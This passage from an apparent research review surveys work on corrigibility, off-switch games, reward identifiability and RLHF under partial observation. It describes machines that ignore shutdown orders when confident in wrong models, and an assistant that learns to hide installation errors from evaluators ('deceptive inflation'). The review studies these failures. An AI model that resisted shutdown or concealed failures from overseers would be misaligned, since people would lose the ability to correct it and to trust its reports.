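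*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds the same effect in a small extension of the off-switch game. The machine has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It proposes the first action, and a person who never makes mistakes tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that the first action is harmful, but the second might still be good. If the second is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on to propose it is worth 99 × ½ = 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. So the machine ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next one.

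The machine defers again if the person can also answer "wait". Someone who says "shut down" when they could have said "wait" is telling the machine that none of its actions is worth taking. The post also points out that the disobedient machine is still fairly cautious, since it pauses and asks again instead of carrying out the rejected plan. It does this only while it has something left to ask.

### Disobedience with a correct model

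Whether the loss of deference is harmful depends on what the machine has come to believe. If its beliefs have converged on what people really want, it ignores an order only when the order is a mistake by their own standards. Those standards include any value people place on staying in charge, so the machine would allow for that too. But if it has settled on the wrong values, it overrules people where they are right. A comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a machine convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that they are biased against admitting to such plain tastes.

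In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied both cases in one model. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has ten features, which could represent things like speed or cost, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights, θ. The robot estimates θ from the orders, which are sometimes mistaken but more often good. Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following every order.

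When the robot's model is correct and the person is perfectly rational, the optimal robot always obeys. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a game where the person tells the machine their preferences about a decision. When the person makes mistakes, the optimal robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. As its estimate of the person's preferences, θ, converges, its advantage over the obedient robot rises to its maximum and its obedience falls to the probability that an order is optimal, so if 60% of someone's orders are optimal, it ends up following 60% of them.

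This last result assumes that the estimate converges. Milli and colleagues show that a Bayesian estimate converges by citing Diaconis and Freedman and assuming realizability.

### Disobedience with a wrong model

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list. It still reached the maximum advantage, because the truth was among its hypotheses and it could learn to ignore the extra features. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes earned less than it would have by obeying every order.

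More data does not help such a robot, and a short calculation shows why. In the simulations, the features of each action are independent draws from a normal distribution. Suppose that the ten true weights are equal in size and that the robot sees only n of the ten features. After many orders, it ranks actions correctly by the features it sees, but the unseen features of the action it picks are random. On average it earns √(n/10) of the best possible reward, which is 71% with five features and 63% with four. If the person's orders earn two thirds of the best possible reward, the robot with five features does slightly better than the person and the one with four does worse. But the robot with four is just as certain of its estimate, and it cannot tell from its posterior that it should obey. Berk's theorem describes the same outcome, in which a learner settles on the least bad of its false hypotheses.

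The robot may disobey even the first order. Suppose there are three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best one, because whenever one outer action is worse than it, the other is better. The robot will therefore never follow an order to take the middle action, even if that action is to do nothing.

Milli and colleagues turned this failure into a test. Their robot adopts the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. With a mild limit on the size of the weights, such a robot follows a first order whenever any weights could explain it. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it would have refused too many, it treats its model as wrong and obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot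 did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same way if it is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. It can infer only the ratio of the weights to the noise from the orders, so assuming the wrong noise level scales every weight in its estimate of θ by the same factor and leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. The same error can change the behaviour of a robot that uses a prior, because the assumed noise determines how much the orders count against the prior.

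Carey objects that the test relies on other parts of the robot working correctly. Suppose the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it registers both as the same action and always carries out the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's predictions of these orders appear perfect to it. It passes the test, stops obeying, and takes the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders while believing that it understands the person.

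### A sign error

Carey's main counterexample needs only one faulty line of code. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Nine robots in ten have the correct formula, but the tenth has a sign error and computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so even teaching it the exact value of θ doesn't change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The person's payoff is then −50, which adds −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and add at most 1.9, so the average cannot exceed 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever orders the person gives.

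Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing, since the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one takes the risky path, but the shutdown order stops it before it does damage, so it earns 0. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

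Hard-coding also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. The designers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly would shut down too and produce nothing. They could instead make shutting down worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on, once the switch is available. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains slightly from avoiding it, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

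The off-switch theorem does not apply to the faulty robot because it assumes a correct posterior. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small module that engineers can verify. This is close to the last resort that Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015. Carey, like Milli and colleagues, put the errors into the models by hand, so their results prove that deference can end in the harmful way, but not how often real designs would contain such errors.

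### Russell's defence

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell replied that the objection depends on a bad prior. A machine becomes certain that people want a universe full of paperclips only if its designers assigned zero probability to every other possibility. With a broad prior, the machine would start out uncertain and converge gradually, and meanwhile it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

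Russell also denied that a machine could get around the off switch by staying on to learn. "Do nothing and keep observing" is an action, and a machine that is not sure people will allow it, say because it is blocking a railway line, has a reason to ask them. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it. This reply holds for a machine with well-founded doubts, but a machine with a faulty model may be sure that staying on is harmless when it isn't.

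Russell thinks a slightly wrong prior might be good enough. If the machine maximises a goal that still gives people 99.9% of what the true goal would have given them, they are probably much better off than they would be by their own efforts. This is hard to dispute, but it measures the error by its consequences, and a small mistake in a model can have large ones. The consequences are small in Milli and colleagues' simulated task, where a robot that misses one of ten equally important features still earns about 95% of the best possible reward. The loss would be greater if the robot could improve the features it sees only by sacrificing the one it doesn't. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign makes the robot expect 54 and deliver −50.

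Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to stop, but if the designers "missed a line of code", the machine would not let them add it. According to the weblog post, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. If it could not, Russell's replies succeed, fully updated deference is not a separate problem, and the remaining difficulty is to give the machine a prior and a model of people that lead it to the truth.

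That difficulty is large, because the defence then needs value learning to give the right answer given unlimited data. Christiano, an alignment researcher who finds learning from people promising, isolated this task in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has nothing more to learn about the person's behaviour, but it still has to work out what the person wants.

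To do better than the person, the machine must decide which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Accuracy, the usual standard for choosing a model, does not help, because a perfectly accurate model of behaviour reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano thinks simple assumptions about error can work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city or running a company. A broad prior, Russell's answer to Yudkowsky, does not supply an account of mistakes.

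### Would permanent uncertainty help?

If a machine defers only until it is certain, one that never becomes certain might always defer. Russell wrote in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a machine may go on learning about human values but "may never achieve complete certainty". Whether the remaining doubt preserves deference depends on whether people's answers can reduce it.

In the earlier example, an action was worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, so acting earned 4 on average, and deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time earned 6.5. If the machine's doubt is permanent in the strict sense, nothing the person says or does bears on it. Deferring to a person who allows the action half the time then earns 2 on average, and deferring to one who always allows it earns 4, the same as acting without asking. The machine therefore gains nothing by asking, even though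 its 30% doubt will never go away. Russell accepts the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He agrees that a machine can replace several possible objectives with their average if no evidence could ever distinguish them, and that it then acts as if it had a single known goal. He adds that this replacement is invalid when more evidence may arrive.

But if people's answers are relevant to the machine's doubt, each answer reduces it. In the same example, one approval from a person with a 5% error rate multiplies the odds that the action is good by 19, raising the probability from 0.7 to about 0.98. If the person's errors are independent, asking for a second approval would then lower the average payoff from 9.6 to 9.3. As Yudkowsky told Russell, the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubt.

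A designer who wants the machine to keep deferring therefore needs it to have uncertainty that people can always reduce but never eliminate. This is possible if new decisions keep raising questions that earlier answers do not settle. That does not happen in Milli and colleagues' model, where θ is fixed and every order is evidence about all later choices.

### The inference ceiling

Deference can also fail in a machine that is still uncertain and learning from people. In the block-building game described earlier, a robot that starts out more than 2/3 sure of the wrong goal builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac attribute this to an "inference ceiling", a limit on how much a single action can teach a robot that assumes the person acts as if alone.

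Suppose that k actions would be equally good for someone with the true goal, and that all of them are among the m actions that would be equally good under a rival goal. A perfectly rational person picks any one of these actions with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. Seeing one of them therefore multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/k and no more. If the robot's probability for the true goal was b, it becomes

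m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

In the block game, the true goal is two blocks at the side, and the rival goal is one block at the side and one on top. Here k is 1 and m is 2, so the odds double.

| Robot's initial probability for the true goal | After the person places a block at the side | Where the robot puts the last block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | On top (wrong) |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | On top (wrong) |
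| 0.3 | 0.46 | On top (wrong) |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | At the side (right) |

Assuming a more rational person does not raise the ceiling, since the formula already describes the limit of perfect rationality. If k equals m, the action gives the robot no information. Otherwise, a person who could repeat such an action would eventually convince the robot. Starting from 0.01, seven doublings of the odds would be enough. The block game ends after one action, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term. The ceiling is most dangerous when the machine can finish something irreversible before the person has enough chances to object.

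Their remedy has the robot interpret each of the person's moves as a signal, whose meaning it works out in stages. The robot first models a person who acts as if alone. It then models a simple robot that learns from such a person and responds with some randomness. Next it models a second person, who anticipates the simple robot's response and chooses the move that leads to the best result. Finally, it interprets the real person's move as if this second person had made it.

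Suppose the robot starts at 0.2, and each correct block scores +1 and each incorrect one −1. With the amount of randomness that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in their plots, the simple robot follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time. It follows a block on top with another on top only 12% of the time, because that first move removes its uncertainty about the goal. Someone who wants one block in each place earns 1.76 on average by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side. Someone who wants both at the side earns more by starting there. Each goal now has its own best first move, and a perfectly rational person always chooses it, so the robot can identify the goal from that one move.

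Before it returns a solution, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks that every goal has its own signal and that the person loses nothing by signalling. The proof also takes the limit of perfect rationality, and the result in the example depends a good deal on this. If people who want one block in each place would notice the difference of 0.44 and start on top 99% of the time, a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the true goal from 0.2 to 0.95. If they started on top only 61% of the time, the same block would raise it to 0.31, no better than the original robot managed. The difference also shrinks as the imagined simple robot becomes less random. With a tenth of the randomness, it is about 0.0025, and a person would have to be extremely discerning to act on it.

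The remedy also keeps the assumption that the person's goal is on the robot's list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect a robot to lose confidence and stop when it sees a move that none of its goals explains, such as a block placed far from the others. But someone who wants a third shape that isn't on the list might also start with a block at the side. The robot would become certain of a wrong goal after one move, faster than the robot that reads no signals.

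## Human values that behaviour cannot reveal, from 2018

A robot can become certain of a wrong goal because the right one is missing from its list. Even if the right goal is on the list, the robot may never find it, because a wrong goal can explain everything the person does equally well. Watching for longer does not help the robot distinguish between such observationally equivalent goals.

Researchers met this problem early in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. A reward function gives a number to each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. A machine in an assistance game has to do something similar to inverse reinforcement learning whenever it learns by watching.

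### What one environment leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given way of behaving optimal. Let R list the reward for arriving in each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its observed policy π, and P_a the same table when it takes action a everywhere. With a discount factor γ, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

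(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following π. So in every state, the agent's own choice must lead on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Many reward functions usually satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every state equally valuable.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like counting in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment, and neither does adding the same constant to each reward. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer sees but different behaviour elsewhere.

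In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y on the way. A different maze can show which is true. Suppose x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If it discounts each step by a factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much as x.

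### Restoring identifiability by varying the task

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment on a given set of states can recover the whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant. The experimenter first finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and otherwise to the worst. An agent that accepts the gamble at q = 0.7 and refuses it at q = 0.6 values its current state between 60% and 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter can test all the states at once and halve the range of possible values each time, so about 21 environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 1%.

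Nobody can redesign a person's world so freely, and Amin and Singh call their experimenter unrealistic. They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze. Some squares were worth 10 to the agent, some were worth 1, and the rest were worth 0. Of more than a thousand methods that used a single maze, the best misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

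These proofs require an agent that never makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often but not always, with a known level of noise λ. In a world with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and one number per state remains free. Cao and colleagues proved that the free numbers are the values of the states. For any values v that an observer cares to assume, exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed behaviour:

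f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and T gives their probabilities.

The ambiguity arises because a choice depends on both what the agent enjoys now and what it expects later. Suppose someone chooses between an evening of study and an evening of television, and studying brings a single benefit the next day. With λ = 1, the log-odds of studying are f + γd, where f is how much more they enjoy studying than watching television, γ is their discount factor, and d is the value of the benefit. If γ is 0.9 and the log-odds are 1, this person may like studying (f = 1, d = 0) or may mostly want the benefit (f = 0.1, d = 1). If a second person with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.6, only f = 0.1 and d = 1 fit both people.

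Cao and colleagues proved more generally that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function determines that function up to an added constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ in a way that separates present rewards from future ones. The estimate is unreliable when the agents are very similar. For example, if the second person's discount factor were 0.85, an error of only 0.05 in the measured log-odds would change the estimate of d by 1.

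*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier identifiability results all assumed exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows down the candidate reward functions by assuming a simple structure, such as mostly zero entries.

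### When nobody knows how the person decides

All these results depend on knowing how the agent turns its wishes into actions. Christiano's imagined machine has a complete table of what a person would do, but lacks this knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without it, the table is compatible with any reward function.

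The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a *planner*, a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Observing the person in new environments does not help, because such a planner exists even when π specifies what the person does in every situation.

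A scientist in this position would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then described three absurd pairs that all reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
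| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they hate most |

The proof that these pairs are simple builds them from the simplest compatible pair in two steps. A short program runs that pair's planner on its reward function to obtain π, and another short program turns π into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore more complex than the simplest one by at most a small constant c, however complicated human behaviour may be.

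A similar argument applies to the correct pair (p, R). Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do with the result. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two sign reversals cancel. It is almost as simple as the correct pair, but it describes someone with exactly the opposite values.

A Bayesian machine with a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit of length. All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so the data never change the odds between them. If reversing the signs takes 10 bits, the machine's odds in favour of the person's real values over their exact opposite can never exceed 1,024 to 1, and the prior could favour the opposite.

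Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Resolving these questions, as a correct pair must, requires information that behaviour does not contain. Their argument seems plausible, but the result about opposite values does not depend on it.

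Simplicity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the correct pair would have a very short description in some languages. But a designer would need to know the correct pair already to choose a language for that reason.

Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Suppose a machine must turn left or right and has no idea which the person wants. If it picks a side, it risks the greatest possible regret, and if it tosses a coin, its average regret is half that.

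### Modest assumptions about people

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer what people want.

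If the machine assumes that people do better than chance by their own standards, it can rule out the explanations that a person wants nothing, always does what they hate, or has values exactly opposite to their real ones. To rule out the explanation that the person never makes a mistake, it also needs some independent evidence about which actions are mistakes.

The assumptions in the identifiability proofs are normative too. Treating people as optimal is simple, but it falsely assumes that they make no mistakes. Another option is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

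### Which ambiguities do harm

A machine does not need the exact reward function if every remaining candidate would lead it to act in the same way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what the machine wants to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). They then worked out what several kinds of data leave open, given a correct model of the person:

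| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that make no difference to the data |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| The action probabilities of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and any change to events that cannot occur |
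| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Any change to impossible events |

*Potential shaping* rewards the agent for entering a state and penalizes it for leaving. Someone who gains 5 units of reward on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving has no new reason to go there. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards over a long history, these terms cancel except for the one at the start.

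Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a person's values than perfect ones. Under the usual model of noise, someone who picks one history over another 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more, and someone who picks it 95% of the time values it about 3 units more. If someone always picks the better history, their choices reveal only the order of their preferences, not whether they would prefer a middling outcome to an even gamble between the best and the worst. But the extra information from noisy choices comes from the assumed form of the noise, so it is wrong if people's mistakes follow another pattern.

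Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment that produced the data, because it does not change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues found that the main exception is data from noiseless comparisons.

### Ambiguity in a new situation

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to each outcome, and another assigns 2 to A and 0 to B. The action is worth 1 on average under both, so a person's choice whether to take it cannot distinguish the hypotheses. If the environment changes so that B occurs 90% of the time, the action is still worth 1 under the first hypothesis, but only 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 under the second. An alternative worth 0.5 would then be worse than the action under the first hypothesis but better under the second.

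A machine that picks the wrong hypothesis loses 0.3 or 0.5 here, but the loss can be much greater. Rewards of 10 for A and −8 for B also average 1 in the old environment, and they make the action worth −6.2 in the new one. For any number L, there are rewards that fit the old data and make the action worth L. The reward for B must be (L − 0.2)/0.8, and the reward for A must be 2 minus the reward for B.

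Skalse and colleagues proved this in general. If the data do not determine how reward is divided among an action's outcomes, then wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward function can give the action any average reward. This can happen even if the machine's predictions of the person converged perfectly in the old environment, where the ambiguity did no harm.

The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of the action. A simple remedy in this example is to ask the person to compare a history that contains A with one that contains B. Noisy comparisons of whole histories rule out moving reward between outcomes that can occur, but they don't constrain the reward for outcomes that were impossible in the old environment and are possible in the new one.

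### A slightly wrong model of the person

So far we have assumed that the machine has a correct model of how people decide. In practice the model is always somewhat wrong, and a small error can have a large effect. Suppose someone is exactly indifferent about paying 1 unit today for a benefit that arrives in 100 days. If they discount each day by a factor of 0.99, the benefit must be worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 units. If the factor is 0.95, it must be worth about 169. A machine that assumes 0.99 when the true factor is 0.95 therefore underestimates the benefit by a factor of more than 60, and observing more choices of the same kind only makes it more confident in the wrong value.

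Skalse and Abate describe many ways that people differ from the standard models. People seem to discount hyperbolically instead of exponentially, and they are often sensitive to risk, which the models ignore. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that these mismatches can lead to large mistakes about the reward, and that more accurate models reduce those mistakes. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that the consequences can be catastrophic if the machine is wrong about which options the person had.

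Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far real behaviour can differ from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They did this because they think nobody will ever eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The same kind of error made robots disobey good orders in the misspecified assistance games described earlier.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

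Companies train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of the system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. If people see everything that happens and choose with the usual kind of noise, unlimited comparisons reveal the total value of every history up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the case where people see only part of what happens.

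In the main example, an assistant installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages hidden. Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, and the installation works half the time. A normal attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides errors is worth 0.

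An evaluator who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure, they value the empty log at −6p and the policy of hiding errors at 3 − 3p. The policy's value exceeds 0.5 whenever p is below about 83%. Even an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not would therefore train the assistant to hide its errors.

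Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system makes people overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and so appears to do better. They also define *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to keep people from underestimating its results. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy learned by RLHF that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse.

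The learner converges on what looks good to the evaluator. More data would not prevent this, because the proof already assumes that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. In simulations of the installation example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly exactly where the theory predicted.

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF misspecifies the evaluator as someone who sees everything. Correcting that model may not be enough. Lang and colleagues considered a learner that knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. They proved that even with unlimited feedback, this learner cannot distinguish between two ways of assigning values to histories if the difference between them averages to zero under those beliefs and some reward function could produce that difference.

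The installation example has such an ambiguity, because a log that reports success looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely and rates the log at 6, the two cases could be worth 6 each, or success could be worth 0 from an honest assistant and 12 from one that would have hidden an error. This is the earlier problem with outcomes A and B, except that the average is over the evaluator's beliefs instead of over chance. A machine that inferred the values 0 and 12 would hide errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

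In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes an at most proportional error in the learned values, though the constant of proportionality can be large if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish histories that differ in value.

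### Modelling what evaluators believe

People do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes evaluators as judging a few features they care about. An evaluator's score for an observation is the sum of the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. The values are fully identifiable if one can write the true features of every history as a weighted sum of the features evaluators believed they saw in their observations.

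In one of its examples, evaluators score pieces of computer code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. One piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluators do not notice. Because they never believed that any piece contained a vulnerability, their scores are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including wanting more of them. A similar problem arises when a guardrail learns from reports of harm and some harm goes unreported.

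The ambiguity disappears if the evaluators also score one piece of code whose vulnerability they notice. Suppose they value validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −10. They score the piece with the unnoticed vulnerability at 3 and the new one at −7, and the difference is the −10 they assign to a vulnerability. They are still wrong about the earlier piece, but the learner can infer their values because it knows what they believed about that piece. A learner that assumed they had noticed everything would see two pieces with the same features and different scores.

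The learner can use a broader belief model than the evaluators' exact one, provided that it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the correct model allows. This condition plays the role of realizability, and the absence of ambiguity plays the role of identifiability. The paper also proves that a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so broadening the model to meet the first condition can make the second harder to meet. It proposes taking the features and beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models, in the hope that these are rich enough to include human concepts.

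Another approach is to let evaluators question the machine about what it did. This raises the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. The machine may have information that people cannot see, and they need a way to get the machine to report it. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved and added that someone would also have to translate the machine's concepts into human ones.

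The installation example has the same structure. Suppose people train a machine to answer questions, using cases in which they know the answer. The machine might learn to report the information it has, or to report what people would believe if they looked at the evidence. Both kinds of machine give the same answers in training wherever people's beliefs are correct, but they differ when the machine has successfully hidden an error. Adding cases in which people were fooled at first and later discovered the truth would expose a machine that repeats their first impressions, but not one that predicts what they would eventually find out. That machine would still give the wrong answer about anything they never discover.

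## Learning in a world with irreversible mistakes, from 2019

A machine that can't answer a question by watching people might experiment instead. This can be dangerous. For example, pulling the lever described earlier would either double a machine's earnings of 1 unit a day or end them forever.

Proofs that an agent will converge on the best behaviour usually require it to try every relevant action, often infinitely many times. This does no lasting harm in a world without traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't undo. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes such a world, in which the agent either can get from any state to any other or is reset after each attempt.

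### Optimal from wherever it ends up

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, did without that assumption. Their agent knows only that its environment is computable, meaning that some computer program could generate it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a discounted average of its future rewards. After a history h, let V*(h) be the value of the best policy and V^π(h) the value of the agent's own. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment it considers,

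V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Both values start from the agent's present position. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. If the lever is a trap, a machine that pulls it on the first day is optimal from the second day onward, even though its regret against leaving the lever alone grows by 1 unit every day.

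Even this lenient standard requires endless exploration. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because they give up too much reward. But in another environment, identical so far, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so it stays at least ¼ below the best possible value. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. They did find a weakly optimal agent for environments without randomness. It starts a burst of random exploration at step n with probability 1/n, and the bursts get longer over time.

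Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that acts randomly can also meet the strong standard. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The probability of exploring goes to zero, but slowly enough that exploration never ends.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied an agent that draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They proved that the expected gap goes to zero if the true environment is on the agent's list. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best policy that also works well in the true environment. Others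 imply lower rewards than the true environment offers, and the agent discards them when it earns more than they imply. The rest imply higher rewards than the true environment can deliver, and the agent finds this out by following their best policies.

Such an agent falls into a trap by acting on a favourable hypothesis that is false. In the lever example, it has a 0.4 probability of drawing the favourable hypothesis on each draw and pulls the lever the first time it does, so the chance that it has not pulled the lever after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Leike and colleagues also proved that regret measured from the beginning grows more slowly than time, but only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable.

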